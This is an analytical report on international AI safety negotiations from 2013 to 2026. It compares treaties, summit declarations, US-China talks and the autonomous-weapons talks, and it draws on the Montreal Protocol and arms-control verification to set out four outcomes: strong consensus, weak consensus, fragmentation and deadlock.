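# Strong consensus, weak consensus, fragmentation and deadlock in international AI safety negotiations: how the outcomes differ and what causes them

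## Who negotiates over AI safety, where, and by what rules

In international AI safety negotiations, governments try to agree on how to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. The negotiations began in 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, decided to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. Governments have since taken up the wider risks of AI at the United Nations, at leaders' summits, in groups such as the G7, in the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states) and in direct talks between the United States and China.

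The Council of Europe has produced a treaty, the summits and clubs have produced non-binding declarations, and the weapons talks have still not opened formal negotiations on legal rules after thirteen years. These results differ partly because the forums give participants different powers to block a text, and the texts they produce carry different legal weight.

### What "AI safety" covers

Diplomats have no agreed definition of AI safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI (systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task) into misuse and malfunction. Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, for instance by faking content, attacking computer networks or building biological or nuclear weapons. Malfunction means that the system itself goes wrong, in ways that range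 from unreliable or biased answers to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop the system. Experts disagree about how likely or how near loss of control is, and some believe it could end in human extinction.

Scholefield and colleagues leave out AI's effects on jobs, the environment and global inequality, issues that governments often put first. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack the technology) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A meeting with AI risk on its agenda may therefore spend much of its time on development.

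Researchers who favour international agreements argue that it is not enough for each country to regulate its own companies, because the harm crosses borders and a country afraid of falling behind will be tempted to skimp on safety. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, would also take cooperation, since the supply chain for AI hardware runs through many countries.

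Military AI belongs in this comparison, although it is usually negotiated in separate forums and the Council of Europe's treaty excludes national defence. The talks on autonomous weapons have run longer than any others and are the clearest case of many states pressing for binding rules on AI against open resistance from military powers. Military AI and AI safety also overlap in practice. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

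The comparison with autonomous weapons has limits. Private companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a government that accepts a rule on these models has to impose it on firms, some of them rich and well connected. A rule on weapons restrains the government's own armed forces, which operate under its direct orders. Autonomous weapons also do not necessarily contain frontier AI.

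### Treaties and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement by which states take on obligations under international law. It binds only the states that choose to join, and joining usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which declares that it means to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally accepting its obligations, normally after its parliament has approved them. The treaty starts to apply when it enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified it.

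A treaty's adoption, signature, ratification and entry into force can be years apart. The Council of Europe's foreign ministers adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The European Union signed in September 2024 and ratified in May 2026. In June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed no date of entry into force for the EU, and Canada and Japan, which had signed in February 2025, had not ratified. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories that month. A treaty can therefore have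 far more signatories than states that are legally bound by it.

The word "framework" in the title indicates that the treaty sets general duties and leaves detail to later texts. The conventional weapons convention is similar. States negotiate separate protocols under it, each a binding agreement on one kind of weapon, and each state chooses which protocols to accept.

Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that carry political weight but no legal obligation. It needs no ratification, so a government can agree to it quickly and drop it just as quickly. In *International AI Institutions*, a survey of proposed bodies for governing AI, Maas and Villalobos (2023) observe that informal norms can be influential and gain adherents, and that they can fill a gap when talks on firmer rules stall. They also note a trend in US policy away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements,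 which affects what the US is likely to sign.

Matching statements are an even looser form of agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each government already thought the policy wise for itself, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

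### The forums and how they decide

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. Ordinary resolutions pass by simple majority and important ones by two-thirds, though the Assembly adopts many without a vote. No large power can veto a resolution, but resolutions on subjects like AI are only recommendations, which states may ignore. A majority can also adopt the text of a treaty, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked that text at a conference that required consensus. But a state that votes against a treaty can stay out of it.

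In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, the annual Global Dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Neither writes rules. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a two-day meeting where governments, companies and scientists exchange experience but do not negotiate or draft treaties. It is open to every country, including the 118 that Camelli and de Mooij count as outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance.

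The conventional weapons convention also belongs to the UN family, but its parties work by consensus, adopting a text only if no participating state objects. This differs from unanimity because a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by keeping silent. A single spoken objection blocks the text, though, and the prospect of one shapes drafts long before the final session. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts the number of parties at 128. Midway through the convention's review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. If all of them were parties, that was well over two-thirds. Yet *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate", and the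 conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The case for the consensus rule is that states with large armed forces have less cause to walk out of talks where nobody can outvote them, and a weapons treaty without those states would restrain few of the weapons.

The leaders' AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, have no charter or fixed membership. The host government chooses the guests and leads the drafting of a statement. Any government that dislikes the text can decline to sign without stopping the others, and signing creates no legal duty.

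Clubs are smaller groups with a standing membership. The G7 brings together seven rich democracies and the EU; the OECD is a larger organisation of mostly wealthy economies; BRICS is a group of emerging powers, including China and Russia. Clubs generally act by agreement of all members. Maas and Villalobos observe that they can often set policy faster because their members already have similar views. This similarity is also a weakness in AI safety negotiations, because China is not in the G7 or the OECD and the United States is not in BRICS. The G20 includes both countries, but its members have less in common. China has also been building its own group. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

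Among regional bodies, the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, matters most here because it has written a treaty on AI. Its 46 members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 outside countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, while companies, academics and civil society groups attended as observers. China took no part in the drafting. A two-thirds majority of the ministers who vote can adopt a Council of Europe treaty, so no member can veto the final text, though each remains free not to join. Any country may apply to join the AI convention. The European Union is the only forum on this list that can pass laws, such as its AI Act, that bind all its members, including any of the 27 that voted against them.

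Talks between the United States and China have no chair and no voting rule. Either side can end them, and each publishes its own account of what the two agreed. After the September 2026 summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese state agency Xinhua more blandly described a dialogue on risks and benefits (*Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The two countries also discuss AI alongside other issues, as their officials did during trade consultations days before the summit (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

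### Why the United States and China are critical states

A critical state is one without which an agreement on a given problem cannot work. Frontier AI has at least two, the United States and China. Their companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, cited by Camelli and de Mooij. More than 150 countries have no such data centres.

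The 90 per cent figure reflects who operates the machines, not where they are, and it combines the American and Chinese shares. The concentration looks milder by location, with the United States, China and the European Union together hosting over half of the world's most powerful data centres. The EU therefore has some influence as a host, and more as a market, but the companies that would have to change their conduct are mostly American or Chinese.

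The United States and China also lead in AI models. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, noted that two American systems, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to reach comparable ability soon, and stressed that people anywhere can misuse a model, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. If only one government accepted limits, companies in the other country could keep building what the agreement forbade, and the first country would still be exposed to the result.

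An agreement would need at least two governments, and one that worked by controlling hardware would need more, because Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips used to train frontier models and a Dutch firm makes the machines those factories depend on. Russia is also critical on autonomous weapons because it is a major military power. But a state's importance does not determine whether it can block an agreement. Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 parties to the weapons convention can block a text, including states whose absence from a treaty would hardly matter. At a summit, even a critical state cannot stop the others from issuing a declaration, though the declaration matters less without its support.

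### The main negotiations, 2013 to December 2026

- November 2013: decision to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Geneva
- May 2014: first informal expert meeting on autonomous weapons, Geneva
- November 2017: first session of the governmental expert group on autonomous weapons, Geneva
- May 2019: OECD AI Principles, Paris
- June 2020: launch of the Global Partnership on AI
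- November 2021: UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, Paris
- February 2023: first summit on responsible military AI, The Hague
- October 2023: G7 Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct
- October 2023: launch of the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, New York
- November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park
- December 2023: first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, New York
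- March 2024: General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, New York
- May 2024: first US–China intergovernmental talks on AI, Geneva
- May 2024: adoption of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, Strasbourg
- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit
- September 2024: second summit on responsible military AI, Seoul
- September 2024: Global Digital Compact, New York
- November 2024: Biden–Xi meeting, Lima
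- February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris
- August 2025: General Assembly resolution 79/325, New York
- February 2026: third summit on responsible military AI, A Coruña
- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- May 2026: Trump–Xi meeting, Beijing
- July 2026: first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva
- July 2026: World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai
- September 2026: Trump–Xi meeting, Washington
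- November 2026: Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Geneva
- November 2026: Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen

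## How the four outcomes are defined and told apart

Researchers assessing these negotiations in 2026 gave different names to much the same events. In March, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, described a deadlock. In July, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reported a more hopeful argument from a policy forum, that the many overlapping rules on AI can work as a coherent system without becoming alike. In November, AI100, a Stanford University project that reviews the state of AI every five years, published its latest report. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the report's main findings that AI governance is fragmented and that states have little consensus on its direction.

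These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. Wilkinson and colleagues focus mainly on binding limits on the most capable AI. They argue that the United States has no reason to constrain its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They accept that governments can coordinate in narrow areas, and they describe most existing efforts as transparency measures, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Their "deadlock" therefore allows for a good deal of agreement on paper. They also wrote six months before the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. Those steps weaken the claim that discussions are at a standstill, although neither restricts what companies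 may build.

The AI100 panel judged the whole field and criticised the texts themselves as well as their number. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Russian news item based on a Japanese newspaper's account, the panel found that declarations from the various summits and conferences have neither legal force nor normative effect, meaning influence on what governments regard as proper conduct. The wording has been translated twice, so it is safer to rely on its general sense.

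Few AI governance documents seem to be legally binding. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* lists 103, six of which create legal obligations. Those six are the EU's AI Act and its 2026 amendment, three national statutes, and the Council of Europe convention, which is the only treaty. The foundation chose the documents itself, so the proportion would differ in another collection. The count also doesn't show whether the non-binding texts have influenced anyone.

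The argument that Tanner and colleagues relay comes from a draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*, and concerns whether officials and companies can find their way through the rules. The draft sorts instruments into layers by how abstract they are, and the number of layers grew from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025. It also identifies "anchors", which are texts that others build on, and "hooks", which are the links between them. One anchor is the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima Process, which is also linked to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. With enough such links, a company that complies with one set of rules has already done much of the work needed to comply with the next.

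This kind of coherence is useful, but it would not show that the critical states agree on limits. Participants at the forum saw the OECD's AI principles as a near-universal anchor, but China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7. A company in Toronto or Milan can therefore face fairly orderly rules while the two governments that matter most for frontier AI have no rules in common.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

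Political scientists have long needed a way to compare agreements that differ in legal form. Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds states, so that a breach has consequences under international law.
- **Precision** is how clearly the rule defines the conduct that it requires, allows or forbids.
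- **Delegation** is how much authority states give to third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

The dimensions can vary separately. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise, but the two governments interpreted and enforced them themselves. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which Western and Communist governments agreed on principles for security and human rights in Europe, was fairly precise but not binding.

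AI agreements differ in the same ways. The Council of Europe convention is binding but vague, like the ozone convention. The EU's AI Act ranks high on all three dimensions, since it sets detailed requirements that regulators and courts enforce. A summit declaration is usually low on all three.

Abbott and colleagues were describing the form of an agreement, which is a poor indicator of how much the agreement requires. Governments could write a binding, precise treaty with its own court that required only what they were already doing.

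### Depth

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose several countries charge import tariffs of 10 per cent and sign a treaty that caps tariffs at 12 per cent. They all comply without changing anything, so the treaty has no depth.

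Downs and colleagues thought selection might explain why states keep most of their treaties even where enforcement is weak, a record from which other scholars had inferred that enforcement matters little. Governments tend to sign agreements that require little of them, and such agreements need little enforcement. A deeper agreement makes each party give up something it wants, so each has more to gain by cheating and needs more assurance that the others will be caught if they cheat.

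Perfect compliance with a declaration that endorses "responsible" AI development may only show that the declaration was shallow. A cap on the size of new models would be deep for the United States and China, because their companies would forgo products they want to build, and each government would want proof that the other's companies had stopped too. The same cap would require no change from a country with no frontier developer, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of depth.

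Depth is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the agreement. Analysts can look at what the state did beforehand, whether it had to change its laws or budgets, and which qualifications its diplomats insisted on. What a state would do without the agreement can also change over time. The matching statements by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons had almost no depth in 2024, but keeping to them would require more of both governments if automated launch decisions later came to look militarily attractive.

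Deeper agreements usually have fewer participants, and drafters who want everyone to agree tend to cut any provision that someone opposes. Wilkinson and colleagues see this danger in the UN's consensus process and note that critics made the same complaint about the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe had a similar worry about harmonising rules, and wanted to let some jurisdictions set a higher standard.

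### A sequence of questions

The four outcomes combine these properties of a text with two facts about its surroundings: whether the critical states take part, and how many frameworks cover the same problem. The four-part division is a synthesis of these ideas, and its boundaries are partly a matter of convenience. To apply it, an analyst has to begin with a particular problem and a particular date, since a state may be critical for one problem and not for another, and governments join and leave agreements. The questions then run as follows:

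1. Is there a common text that the critical states accept? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the text bind those states, in terms precise enough for others to recognise a breach, and does it require them to change what they do? If it does all of this, the outcome is strong consensus. If it binds no one or asks for little, the outcome is weak voluntary consensus.
3. Do several frameworks with different members or rules cover the problem, with no agreed order among them? If so, the field is fragmented.
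4. Has a negotiation on common rules continued or lapsed without result because at least one needed party prefers no agreement to any text on offer? If so, that negotiation is deadlocked.

In "strong consensus" and "weak consensus", the word "consensus" describes what states have accepted. It does not refer to the consensus rule, under which diplomats often adopt very weak texts.

Strong consensus requires every critical state to take part, but they need not delegate authority to a body such as a court. The American and Soviet governments checked on each other without one, so an AI treaty that worked the same way would also count as strong. Weak voluntary consensus can lack one critical state. A declaration does not depend on mutual restraint in the same way, so it can still express what most important governments accept, though calling it a consensus is then harder to justify.

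For a treaty, acceptance means ratification, not just signature. The name "weak voluntary consensus" is imperfect. The category includes treaties that bind their parties to do what they already do, because such treaties are shallow, although they are not voluntary in law. It would also include a non-binding text that led governments to make large changes, although "weak" would understate its effect. The Helsinki Final Act shows that this can happen, since dissidents in Eastern Europe used its human rights provisions to press their governments.

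A single text cannot represent both strong and weak consensus at the same time, but fragmentation and deadlock can occur together, because fragmentation describes a whole field and deadlock describes a particular negotiation. Both are present in the case of autonomous weapons. The Geneva talks have gone on since 2014 without agreed rules, while the General Assembly has passed its own resolutions on the subject and a separate series of summits has issued principles for military AI in general. Deadlock can also exist alongside a soft-law text, since the governments that accepted the text may still be unable to agree on binding rules for the same problem.

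Fragmentation should be judged by the number of competing frameworks, not the number of meetings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists a G7 summit, the UN Global Dialogue, two International Telecommunication Union events and a Chinese conference within about six weeks in 2026. The Global Dialogue drafts no rules, so it counts as a meeting and not as a competing framework. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would add a competing framework if it issued rules that differed from those of other bodies.

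Different rules may also be less opposed than they look. One speaker at the forum covered by Tanner and colleagues noted that governments can appear to diverge when they are only moving in the same direction at different speeds. Another distinguished interoperability, where technical systems can exchange and use information, from compatibility, where different laws can coexist. Two countries may have compatible laws even if they made different policy choices.

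Deadlock is the hardest of the four outcomes to identify from outside, because its definition depends partly on what a government prefers. Slow talks and deadlocked talks can look alike for years. The best evidence of deadlock is that a government keeps refusing after being offered concessions, or refuses to begin negotiating, as when Russia objected in November 2026 to the word "negotiate" in the mandate for the weapons talks. Some subjects are not being negotiated at all, and these fall outside all four categories. Much of what Wilkinson and colleagues call deadlock is in this group, because they largely explain why governments do not start negotiating binding limits on frontier AI.

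### Text, behaviour and risk

All of these questions classify agreements by what states have accepted, not by whether anyone then behaves differently or whether any change in behavior makes AI safer. In October 2024 a Carnegie Endowment analysis compared the mass of summits, declarations and voluntary commitments to a "governance spectacle". That is a claim about their effect, and proving it would require showing that governments and companies did what they would have done anyway.

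A non-binding text can change behaviour when something else gives people a reason to follow it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Wilkinson and colleagues note that most major AI companies have agreed to follow it. The code helps them meet their legal duties under the AI Act, so much of the incentive comes from the law. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that the code is contested and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. Tanner and colleagues report a view from their forum that voluntary frameworks depend on disclosure, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a company has kept its promises.

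An agreement can change behaviour without lowering risk. States might follow a rule that addresses only a minor danger, or careful developers might slow down while careless ones carry on. Risk can also fall without any agreement, if two governments separately decide that a practice is too dangerous. A strong consensus therefore does not guarantee safety, and a weak one may do some good. The distinction between strong and weak consensus still matters for dangers that come from competition, because a text that leaves both rivals free to continue gives neither a reason to hold back.

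### A borderline case: the summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover far more than autonomous weapons, including software that helps commanders make decisions. Each has ended with a non-binding text that governments can endorse, and support from the critical states has declined over time.

On 5 February 2026, the final day of the third summit, in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its "Pathways to Action", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, put the number at 40. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45. It includes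 24 of NATO's 32 members, among them France, Germany and the United Kingdom, as well as Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on it.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
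| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from RSIS, which is more reliable here than Dawn because it treats the two summit texts separately. Dawn's report treats them as one and leaves China out of both endorsements.

The A Coruña text is easy to place on the legal dimensions because it creates no new obligations. In REAIM (2026), the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to follow its recommendations, addressing companies and universities in the same terms as themselves. They call for confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis" and for sharing information about national policies "where consistent with national security". The text's firmest language, on compliance with international law, repeats duties that states already have.

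The text's precision is uneven. It calls for human involvement that is "appropriate" to the operational context, the system's capabilities, the training and fatigue of its operators and several other factors, leaving much to each army's judgement. Other recommendations are concrete enough for an outsider with access to check, including a structured training phase before personnel use a system in operations, audit trails throughout a system's life, and a national contact point such as a chief officer for responsible AI. The text also mentions that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence could outpace methods for testing reliability, but it proposes no limit on either.

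The final text contains no delegation. An independent commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a permanent dialogue mechanism, a central network of experts and a binding agreement to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but RSIS found none of these in the text. The nuclear omission was predictable because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risks.

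Depth is harder to judge. Armed forces that already test their systems and train their operators would have little to change. Yet Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. That suggests they thought they might have to change something, even though the text had no legal force. The foreign ministry of Spain, the host country, had presented the summit as the move "from principles to implementation", and support fell as the recommendations became more practical.

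The text may not explain the whole decline. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries wary of signing joint agreements. RSIS also cites worsening relations between Washington and Beijing and a delay of several months, during which the process lost momentum. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Three summits are too few to separate these explanations with much confidence.

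The answers to these questions differ from summit to summit. The Hague text was a weak voluntary consensus, at least for the United States and China. Seoul was a borderline case because its text gained endorsements overall and kept that of the United States, but lost China's. Neither country accepted the A Coruña text, so it fails the first question and is best described as the voluntary programme of a coalition of mostly middle powers.

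Military AI governance is fragmented because its frameworks have different members and no agreed hierarchy. Besides REAIM, the General Assembly has passed two resolutions on military AI, and the Geneva weapons talks cover some of the same issues. GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) describes the UN track as more formal and more inclusive of states. The rivalry between the frameworks is mild, however. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both resolutions, RSIS regards the UN track as complementary, and the A Coruña text describes REAIM as a place to develop ideas for parallel initiatives.

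REAIM is not deadlocked either. The American and Chinese refusals did not stop others from endorsing the text, and nobody at the summit was trying to conclude binding rules. In February RSIS could not say whether there would be a fourth meeting, but Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in April 2027, Africa’s first* reports that Kenya has since agreed to host one. Even if all 45 endorsing states follow the recommendations in the meantime, their armies may become more careful with AI without much reducing the danger of an accident between American and Chinese forces.

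## Strong consensus

No AI agreement yet meets the test for strong consensus, but the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals does. The countries that made and used most of these chemicals accepted common, binding and precise limits on them, and then had to change their industries to comply.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The protocol grew out of a much weaker treaty. At Vienna in March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on ozone research and take "appropriate measures", but they could not agree on any cut in CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two and a half years later, in Montreal, they agreed that industrial countries would freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. They signed the protocol before the Vienna convention had entered into force, so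 slow ratification of a framework need not delay the rules that follow it.

The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, but those countries had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This meant that a group of small countries could not bring it into force by themselves, and no large consumer had to start cutting while most others stayed out.

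Trade rules then penalized countries that stayed out. Parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the protocol, and later imports of goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol could be exempted if it showed that it kept to the limits. The rules reduced the worry that factories would move to countries without limits and that those countries would take over the market.

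Developing countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and could reasonably object to paying to fix it. The Montreal Protocol gave those that consumed little of the controlled chemicals ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

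The parties to the Montreal Protocol could also tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could adjust the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the new limits would bind every party without further ratification. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that each state had to ratify. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. An agreement on frontier AI would need a similar procedure, since any technical limit would soon be out of date.

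The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had advantages that AI negotiators lack. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, and the chemical companies eventually came to support regulation. The protocol also did not need international inspectors, because governments reported their own figures and scientists could measure the gases in the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Training an AI model leaves no comparable chemical trace for researchers to measure.

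### What inspections achieved in weapons agreements

Arms control may be a closer guide to agreements whose parties distrust each other. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five sets of arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Three of the five had inspections.

| Arrangement | Inspections | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes | Iran hid nuclear work until an opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
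| START treaties between the United States and Russia | Yes | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and technology exports | No | Russia blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods |

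Wasil and colleagues conclude that robust verification is essential. Their best evidence is the biological weapons case, because the Soviet programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and came to light only when some of its scientists defected. But all five arrangements they studied failed in some way, and inspectors were not the first to uncover Iran's nuclear programme. Five cases chosen for their resemblance to AI also cannot show how much inspections contributed to any success, because governments may simply accept inspectors more readily when they already want an agreement to work.

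Inspectors can turn an accusation into an official finding. After the 2002 revelations, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. Sanctions followed, and then the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring. The United States left that deal in 2018 although the agency's reports still showed Iran complying, so good verification could not save the agreement once a critical state no longer wanted it.

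A finding also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The chemical weapons treaty allows a member to demand an inspection of another at very short notice, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop the inspection. Yet when investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons, Russia protected it with vetoes in the Security Council, and the strongest step the treaty's members took was to suspend some of Syria's rights under the treaty in 2021. An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council would be even weaker, because the United States and China, the two states that would most need watching, could each veto action against themselves.

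The START treaties avoided this problem by leaving enforcement to the two parties. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's sites, the two governments exchanged data, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. This approach might suit the United States and China, but it makes the agreement depend on the rest of their relationship. Vladimir Putin suspended New START, the last of these treaties, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would respect the limits on warheads, but neither could now confirm that the other was doing so, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly lead either government to suspend a bilateral AI agreement.

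In 2001, the United States rejected a plan to verify the biological weapons ban. According to Wasil and colleagues, it did so because American officials thought violators could still hide work at undeclared sites and worried that inspections would expose commercial secrets. These objections are compatible, since inspectors can learn secrets at the sites they visit and still miss an undeclared one. Frontier AI developers could raise both.

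### The Council of Europe convention: a treaty without the critical states

The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest to a strong agreement if judged only by its legal form. It binds its parties and allows no reservations except a limited one for federal states. It covers the whole life of an AI system, and parties must have measures for assessing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses incompatible with those values.

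In the Council of Europe (2024) text, however, many duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that already has suitable laws can comply by keeping them. Other duties, including testing systems before their first use, apply only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". These phrases make the convention adaptable but also make a breach hard to identify.

The convention's largest gap is its coverage of private companies. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it can apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, three parties or signatories have filed declarations on this point. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, and Ukraine has opted for other measures. The EU will apply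 the principles through its existing AI Act, so the convention adds little to what EU law already requires.

Early drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention were stricter than the final text. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published versions and found that those of 2022 and early 2023 covered both public and private actors and gave people specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights. Official guidance published with the final text also lets governments meet their duty regarding private companies with voluntary measures. Civil society groups blamed the United States for weakening the text, but the negotiating records are confidential and Stoyanova could not document any one country's influence.

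The exemptions matter even more for AI safety. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though they are still expected to respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), the official guidance extends the security exemption to any organisation doing such work. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and keep it in-house without clearly coming under the convention.

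The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, also criticized these gaps. It wanted tighter limits on the security exemption and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

There is a reasonable case for starting with general rules. A preparatory study in 2020 argued that detailed obligations might be premature and could obstruct innovation, and that more states would join a flexible treaty. Stoyanova adds that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because courts can use the convention's principles to develop human rights law. This could matter in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights can rule against governments, but the court has no authority over the United States or China.

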